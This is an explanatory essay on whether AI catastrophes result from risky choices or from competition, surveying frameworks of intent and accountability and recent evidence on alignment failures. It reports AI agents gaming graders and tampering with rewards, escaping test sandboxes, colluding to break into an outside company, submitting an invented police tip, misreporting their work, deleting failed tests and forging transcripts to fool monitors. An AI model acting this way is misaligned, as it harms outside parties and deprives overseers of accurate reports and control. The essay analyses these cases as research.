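# Are AI catastrophes chosen? Risky research decisions, competition and unsolved alignment

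## What would it mean for an AI catastrophe to be chosen?

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a catastrophe from it would be chosen. Some think it would result from decisions by researchers and companies to make AI systems more powerful before they know how to make them safe. Others think individual decisions explain little, because competition between companies and between states would produce the same systems no matter who abstained. In this dispute, a catastrophe means harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, including a lasting loss of human control over AI.

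Both positions have prominent defenders. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. They complained that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the defendants, had argued the opposite in January. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adding that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in democratic countries stopped.

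The disagreement is hard to settle as stated because "chosen" can mean anything from wanting the harm to overlooking it, and the idea that dangerous AI arises "on its own" is at least as ambiguous. Distinguishing these meanings takes some knowledge of how people make these systems.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their engineers set up a neural network and train it on examples, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. When its output is wrong, an algorithm changes the strengths of these connections (the "weights") to improve the next output.

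The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides AI development into six overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular job. In post-training, they shape the base model's behaviour with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded, for instance because a person rated it highly or it produced a correct answer to a mathematics problem. They alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification. Next they build the model into a product, adding filters against harmful requests and software that lets the model use tools. They then deploy the product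 within the company or to customers, and afterwards monitor its performance and update it. Developers can keep the model's weights private or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

People make decisions at each of these stages about what to reward, which tests to run and what result is good enough. But training produces the patterns inside the network without anyone writing them, and tests before release cover only part of what the model will encounter in real use.

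This is why researchers distinguish a system's capabilities from its alignment. Capabilities are what the system can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. Alignment means making the system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. For example, the ability to find security holes in software is a capability. If a model's instructions don't cover what to do with a hole, its alignment determines whether it reports the hole to the software's owner or exploits it. Critics who say developers take undue risks largely mean that they are advancing capabilities ahead of alignment. This criticism applies most strongly to the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at almost all intellectual work.

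### Three senses of "on its own"

The claim that dangerous AI arises on its own is false if it means that nobody decides to build it, because people have to approve a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, months of running time and hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei comes close to this claim when he writes that powerful AI can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and raw computation. But his surrounding argument is about how simple the recipe is and how many others would follow it. He is arguing that any one builder could be replaced, which is compatible with every builder choosing to build.

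A more serious meaning is that people deliberately built a system that then gained properties none of them wanted. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a fictional email assistant that learns by getting positive feedback whenever a user sends a reply it suggested. Users send more of these replies when the assistant has made them nervous about the other person. Over the years its advice drifts, until a large part of the population is anxious about writing to anyone and quick to take offence. The company chose to launch the product and to count sent messages as success, but it did not design or want this effect.

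The phrase can also mean that many reasonable acts added up to a harm that nobody controlled. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell use as an example, stock-trading programs from different companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US market within minutes. The firms chose to run their programs but not to cause a crash, and probably no single firm could have prevented it by not trading that day.

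Evidence for one of these meanings gives little support to the others. If a model learned to deceive its testers although nobody trained it to, that would be a case of unwanted properties, but it wouldn't show whether a rival would have built the same model a month later.

### Degrees of intent

Lawyers rank the ways a person can cause harm, and a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, set out the ranking. At the top is intent, where the person wants the harm, like a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon. Next is oblique intent, where the person knows the harm will come as a side effect of something else. Recklessness means knowing that it might come. Negligence means the person did not know of the chance but should have. An accident in the strict sense is an error that nobody could have expected the person to foresee.

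Most of the dispute is about recklessness. Its counterpart in AI is deliberate risk-taking, which means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk of catastrophe, but without wanting the harm. The word "substantial" matters a great deal here. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and one who puts it at one in ten both know of a risk, but only the second is clearly gambling with other people's lives.

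Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote *TASRA*, says in AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers of systems that could one day overpower humans. If he is right, such a catastrophe could hardly be an unforeseeable error on their part, even if the exact mechanism surprised them. But Russell also says that each of these executives probably wants to "disarm" and cannot do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. This is one observer's reading of other people's minds, so it deserves limited weight, but it does show that a person can knowingly accept a risk while under heavy pressure to accept it.

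Companies are harder to place on the ladder than individuals, because a tester may know about a fault that the board doesn't, and a board can deliberately avoid finding out.

### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and accidents, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers risks that come from the incentives and circumstances in which people act, more than from one person's malice or error.

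Their illustration is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to make mobilisation decisions fast and all at once, and so contributed to a war that many historians see as largely the result of defensive decisions. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. (How much the railways mattered is still in dispute, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

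The proposal comes with a useful test, which is whether the danger would have dropped sharply if a single agent had behaved differently, for example if the terrorist had lost interest or the engineer had taken more care. If so, the labels of misuse and accident are adequate. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The test concerns marginal risk, the amount by which one actor's decision changes the total probability of catastrophe.

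Real cases tend to fall under several labels at once. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software, which would have made the crash a simple accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had chosen to switch the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit.

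Whittlestone and a co-author conclude from cases like this that any risk can be viewed structurally, and that structural risks are not a separate class. On their account, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contributed to a given danger, but little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is "structural".

David Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), claims that the large majority of extinction-level risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". The post mainly objects to sorting every risk as either accident or misuse. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, and argues that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound like bad luck and absolves the people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Krueger also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world;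 most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of extinction for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that when a product fails, "accident" suggests that its maker is at fault, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, and to miss the incentives to be less careful.

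Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wanted to keep some word for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers assume that warnings about AI concern villains, even when repeatedly told otherwise. Byrnes also argued that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident" and that Byrnes's definition assumes a single AGI started by a single group of people. Byrnes then gave an example that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse", in which two countries at war each order their AGIs to win, the AGIs do roughly as ordered, and humanity dies in the crossfire. The two did end up agreeing that accident and misuse make a bad dichotomy for risks of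 this size.

A fair amount of that exchange is about the connotations of the word "accident", and Byrnes wondered whether any of it was about more than that. Some of it was, because whether people wanted a harm is a separate question from whether they knew they were risking it. Byrnes uses "accident" to mean only that they didn't want it.

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, goes further and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that once AI systems act as agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to pursue a goal on its own, and what follows will look much the same as if the system had gone wrong unprompted. Many of the same safeguards, such as monitoring, would work against both. This may well be the right approach for people who build defences, but it does not help with the question of choice, because the two cases differ in whether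 a person's instruction started the events, and Ngo sets that step aside.

### Sorting a catastrophe by who is accountable

Critch and Russell offer a finer classification, adapted from fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. They assume that AI has caused harm on the scale of a society, then ask a series of questions about the case. The answer to each question either determines the case's type or leads to the next question.

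| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
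| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
| Are the creators primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

The flash crash is an example of Type 1, as is Critch and Russell's story about an economy of fully automated companies. For Type 2, they imagine a social media company that generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, then accidentally leaks the hate speech. The email assistant is an example of Type 3. For Type 4, they describe a firm that has found through automated testing that it gains users by getting people to create problems for one another. Employees protest, but the firm keeps putting off a change because the strategy is profitable.

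An invented case shows how to apply the questions. A company sells an AI agent that balances supply and demand on the electricity grids of a dozen countries. In testing, the agent's score rises when human operators leave it alone, and in one simulated run in fifty it omits a coming shortage from its reports. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. The testers tell the executives that the danger is serious, but a rival plans to launch within the month, so the executives go ahead. That winter, an unreported shortage brings the grids down for weeks. The company is a unified creator that expected a major impact. It had been told of a substantial risk and, assuming the executives believed their testers, expected one. Since it also meant no harm, the case is Type 4.

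The same blackout, with the same deaths, would be a different type if people had known different things. It would be Type 3 if the tests had missed the fault. It would be Type 2 if the engineers had built the agent as a prototype for one small town and utilities had copied it across a continent. It would be Type 1 if agents from a dozen firms, each sound when tested alone, had brought the grids down by reacting to one another.

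The tree has weaknesses that matter for the dispute. It assumes that the creators share one expectation, but if the executives had dismissed their testers' estimate, the question about substantial risk would have two answers. It is also unclear who counts as the creator when criminals retrain an open-weight model that its developer published in good faith. More seriously, executives who dread the risk but launch because a rival is about to launch anyway are classified as "willful indifference", along with executives who do not care, because the path to Type 4 takes no account of the rival. This kind of classification can establish that someone made a risky decision without explaining why.

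Writers on AI risk in general are split over intent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and coded the causes of 1,480. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and intent was unclear in the sources for the rest. In the sources, AI systems cause 42% of the risks and human decisions cause 38%. Only 13% of the risks arise before deployment, when developers make many of the decisions at issue here.

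These percentages measure how authors describe risks, not how likely the risks are. The definition of intent also limits their use. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is an unexpected one. A known side effect therefore counts as intentional. Deliberate risk-taking, which is at the centre of the dispute, has no category of its own and is hard to place. A developer who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster does not expect it, but could not claim to be surprised if it happened.

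### The necessity claim and the explanation claim

People who say that an AI catastrophe would be chosen are making two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The necessity claim is that catastrophe requires a risky decision. On every route to it, someone goes ahead when they know, or should know, of a substantial danger. Requiring only that someone made a decision would be too weak a standard, because somebody decides to build every AI system. A single plausible route on which everybody acted reasonably, given what they could have known, would refute the claim.

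An early version of this idea was used to reassure people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a passage quoted by Luke Muehlhauser that robots could take over the world only through "many stupid engineering mistakes" and zero regard for safety. In an interview with Time, LeCun said that switching on an untested superintelligent system would be as stupid as putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. Krueger could accept most of that premise and reach the opposite conclusion, because Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly by default.

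The explanation claim is that choices explain the danger better than competition does. Competition here means an AI race, in which developers or states gain by being first and each fears that slowing down would give a rival the lead. Suppose more cautious people replaced the heads of the leading developers while the race continued. Then suppose instead that the current heads stayed and the race ended. The claim is right if the first change would reduce the danger more than the second.

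Either claim can be true without the other. Russell's remarks to AFP are consistent with necessity being true and explanation being false. In that case, executives take the risk knowingly, but any who refused would be replaced by someone who would take it. Explanation could also be true and necessity false, if a few routes to catastrophe involved no culpable decision but most of the actual danger came from a few reckless people whom others would not have imitated. Blame is a separate question, since a person can be at fault for an act even when refusing would have changed nothing.

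## Can dangerous behaviour appear in an AI system without anyone wanting it?

Developers have repeatedly found behaviour in their models that they did not want or ask for, and in 2026 some of it affected other people's computers. Reinforcement learning explains much of this, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well, even if it does so for a bad reason.

### How training rewards the wrong thing

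In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. The score often depends only on the result.

Suppose an AI system has to write a program, and it gets one point if the program passes a set of tests and nothing otherwise. Out of a hundred attempts, two solve the problem and six make the tests report success without solving it. All eight earn the same point, so three quarters of the reward goes to cheating. On harder tasks that share grows, because honest attempts succeed less often while cheating stays as easy as before. The developer didn't ask for cheating, but rewarded it because they failed to notice that a program could fool the tests.

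An older example of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing video game in which players pick up rewards at checkpoints along the course. Anthropic recounts in a post on reward tampering that an AI system trained on the game never finished the race. It circled the checkpoints endlessly because that gave a higher score.

Attempts to reward good conduct can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run from February in which the company rewarded a model for honesty, and the model learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The model also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer, a habit that had spread from tasks that did. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the tasks.

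Writing notes to an imaginary reviewer is a harmless habit, but if a habit learned in one kind of task can appear in others, a habit of cheating might spread in the same way.

### Narrow training with wider effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case of such spreading, which they called emergent misalignment. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then not only wrote insecure code but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general requests. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

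Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so extra training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code did not have the effect either when the examples presented the code as educational, so the flaws in the code were not enough. The remaining difference is that in the harmful version the assistant gave people insecure code without a good reason. One plausible reading is that the training strengthened a general pattern of acting against the user.

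A developer would have to be careless or malicious to train a product on such examples. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more ordinary way for dangerous behaviour to arise, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about loopholes in coding tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that had those loopholes. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the coding tasks came from the development of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the tested model cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools without being trained or told to do so. Training on the invented documents alone did not raise the team's measure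 of misalignment, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused the misbehaviour.

Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic publishes neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports their results for four open-weight models and three loopholes. As a control, they repeated the training with the loopholes closed. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway during training.

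Learning to cheat can evidently lead to other misconduct, but it does not do so reliably. In the version with invented documents, two of the four models learned to cheat. Their average rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%, depending on the run. Most of this came from a single test, in which a model could frame a colleague, and in one run the model did so 65% of the time. The larger of the two models was clearly worse than its control. The smaller one's result was less certain, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. In another version, which combined the documents with the prompt, misalignment fell in the largest of the four models. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone made two models worse, contrary to Anthropic's result.

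In the most informative follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues took a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, and trained it on 80 of the company's real training environments, each made up of a task, its tools and a grader. Anthropic's monitoring had caught models cheating in some of these environments, and reviewers had found that models could cheat in the rest. The control was the same model before this training.

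In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. The control never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

But the misbehaviour was narrower than in the November study. In tests with no obvious grader, the model seemed well aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, likewise found that learned exploits transfer to other tasks in limited ways. The attacks in the Anthropic study were also not real, since another AI model simulated every outside system.

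The researchers put the flawed environments together on purpose, but such environments are common in normal training. When Anthropic reviewed its own training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

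### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes in software. It ran them as agents, which can use tools and issue commands for hours without a person directing each step. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, and they were not supposed to communicate with one another. They got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

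OpenAI let in three outside investigators for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

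In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had been looking for the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could fool it. In their chain of thought, the reasoning that such models write out as they work, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but cited helping the other agents cheat as a reason to join.

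Very hard or impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that works for hours on a task it cannot solve has little left to try except cheating, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

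Training had prepared the agents for this behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In rare cases, agents had also learned to leave one another messages through channels that nobody had provided for that purpose.

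This closely resembles what happened to Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model, which reproduced parts of the attack in simulation. Qi and colleagues conclude only that reward hacking is a "plausible risk factor" behind such incidents. Their caution is reasonable, because the experiment shows what this kind of training can do to one model but cannot establish why another company's model behaved as it did.

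### A false tip to the police

Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude models had exploited a flaw in server software, reached data that its owners had restricted, got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in security incidents it had reported over the summer.

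According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the website contained no description of the killer.

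The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". This looks more like a gap in a list of rules than reward hacking, because the model had no answer key to steal. A person with the same list would have known not to invent evidence in a murder case. Alignment is supposed to cover situations that developers did not foresee, and here it failed to.

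### Are the tests contrived?

Before these incidents, much of the evidence for dangerous behaviour came from staged tests, and some researchers thought it weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not share. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

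Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming. Many studies rely on anecdotes or lack proper controls, and few set out in advance what would count as scheming. Some researchers also write as if models had beliefs and desires, when a simpler explanation would do. One well-known test by Anthropic gave a model evidence of an employee's affair, and the model used it for blackmail. The scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the model's goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result revealed little about what it would do elsewhere. (A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog mentions substantial progress in reducing the behaviour on that test.)

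The critics also describe a model that is told to finish a set of problems, then told to shut down halfway through. If it sometimes carries on, researchers may report that it resists being shut down. A model with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, but nobody would consider that dangerous. The critics do not deny that scheming is possible, and they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

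The real cases partly answer this criticism. Nobody wrote the Hugging Face break-in as a story to tempt a model, and the servers belonged to a real company. But OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, switched off safeguards and set them tasks they could not solve, which is much the same pressure critics object to in staged tests. The police tip is a better answer because the job was mundane and nothing in it called for deceit, though the tip was far less harmful than the break-in.

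Researchers can learn little about how often AI systems misbehave from the incidents that reach the news, so they need to count cases. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete.

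Attacks on outside systems are much rarer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported searching roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and finding four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during security tests that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic found no other incidents as severe.

There is also evidence that tests make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the wrong purpose for the test made it do substantially worse. Some failures in staged tests may therefore happen because models misunderstand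 the test's purpose.

Research has used better controls since the critics wrote. Golechha and colleagues compared their models with ones trained without loopholes, and Qi and colleagues compared theirs with an earlier version of the same model.

An AI system's intentions remain hard to infer from its behaviour, and Anthropic has had to correct its own claims about them. In July it said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had written in its chain of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. By then its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the target was real barely affected its behaviour, and it stopped only when the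 evidence was unambiguous. An experiment like this shows which evidence changes a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own explanation.

Whether a model "wanted" anything may not matter much to the dispute over whether AI catastrophes are chosen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same damage whether they had goals in a human sense or were repeating patterns that training had rewarded.

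### What people chose

In none of these cases did anyone ask for the harmful behaviour. People did choose the conditions in which it appeared.

| Case | What nobody chose | Training or task that people chose | Access and supervision that people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 2025 | Harmful answers to general requests | Training on code with security holes | A research study of the models' answers |
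| Reward hacking, November 2025 | Sabotage and help for malicious actors | Coding tasks with known loopholes | Tests that researchers had designed to detect misalignment |
| 80 flawed environments, 2026 | Willingness to attack outsiders for a high score | Environments selected because models could cheat in them | Simulated tools, with no real targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Collusion between agents and a real break-in | Large-scale training with imperfect checks for cheating, then a hacking test | Safeguards off, a shared internal service within reach, no live monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
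| Websites, reported October 2026 | An invented murder tip and evasion of restrictions | In the police case, made-up tasks on random web pages | Live internet access, incomplete instructions, detection of the tip only after two months |

OpenAI switched off its safeguards to measure the most its models could do, partly to decide what protection they needed before release. But this choice had a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the normal instructions and software of its coding product could cut attacks on forbidden systems by more than 99%.

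The company also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and allowed security tests to resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

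OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to faster action. If so, the restart looks more like negligence than recklessness, because the people in charge did not know how large a risk they were taking but had information that should have prompted them to find out. This explanation relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the company had handled the incident, and checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their remit.

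Better monitoring might have made up for the mistake. OpenAI already checked the reasoning of some agents that its staff used for coding, but had not extended this to most research work. It says the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic responded to the website cases by turning off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

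## What can alignment techniques not yet do, and why does that make research risky?

Developers use five main methods to keep AI models behaving as intended: they train models on feedback, train them on written principles, test them before release, monitor them in use and try to read their internal activity. All five help with today's models, but each relies on an assumption that becomes less likely to hold as models become more capable than the people and programs checking them.

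### Training on feedback

Developers train modern chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped invent while leading alignment research at OpenAI. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Engineers collect many such choices and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them by scoring each answer. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers an answer with score a to one with score b is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

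All this assumes that people can recognise a good answer. Suppose a model can write either a sound analysis or a flawed one that looks more impressive, and 60% of raters prefer the flawed one. The reward model will score flawed analyses about 0.4 points higher, and training will push the model towards them, even though four raters in ten saw the problem. Better raters would fix this only while there are people who understand the work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the task to a five-year-old supervising an adult. In Field (2026), *‘Sock puppets’*, Hinton and Christiano call this training method a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

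Raters also disagree, and Roth's course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* treats this as a voting problem. If three raters rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores for the answers can match all three majority preferences. This problem does not get worse as models become more capable, but better raters would not remove it.

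Developers can replace human raters with AI models, which are cheaper and may notice more. But the developers then have to trust the AI judge, whose own training depended on feedback. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways for a weak judge to supervise a stronger system. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of the judge. Its proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

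Some work needs no such judge. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) recounts how Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's opinion of its own argument. No equivalent program exists for checking whether a business plan is honest or a safety experiment is well designed.

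### Training on written principles

In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles for the model to follow. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace the human ratings in the procedure above. One advantage is that anyone can read the principles and see what the developers were aiming for.

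But the developers have to assume that the model understands the principles as they do, even in situations they never considered. Narrow rules, like the instructions that failed to stop Claude from inventing a murder tip, leave gaps. A broad principle such as "be honest" covers more, but the model has to interpret it. Since the model also grades its answers, a mistaken idea of honesty can affect both the answers and the grades. People can catch such mistakes by reading samples, but again only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

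### Testing before release

Testers put models through thousands of staged situations to look for deception, help with weapons and attempts to escape supervision. Even tests run honestly can miss rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model handling 100 million tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

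Testers can't responsibly create the situation that matters most, in which an AI system has a real chance of seizing control. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Testers have to infer how a model would behave in these contexts from how it behaves in safe ones. More capable systems will meet more situations in which going rogue could succeed, and will probably be better at distinguishing those situations from tests.

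Models can already recognise some tests without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, found by examining the model's internal activity before its release. Testers therefore cannot take a model's silence as evidence that a test seemed real to it. The finding does not establish that the model behaved better because it recognised a test.

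### Monitoring

Developers can also supervise a model while it works, often by having another AI system read its chain of thought and alert staff to anything suspicious. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that OpenAI was not using this kind of monitoring on the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, although the physicist Barak Shoshany has called containment and monitoring "disproven" because of it.

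This kind of monitoring relies on models writing down what matters and not altering the record. The agents in the July attack researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. According to Henry, the METR investigators found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and could not rule out that they had missed more skillful ones.

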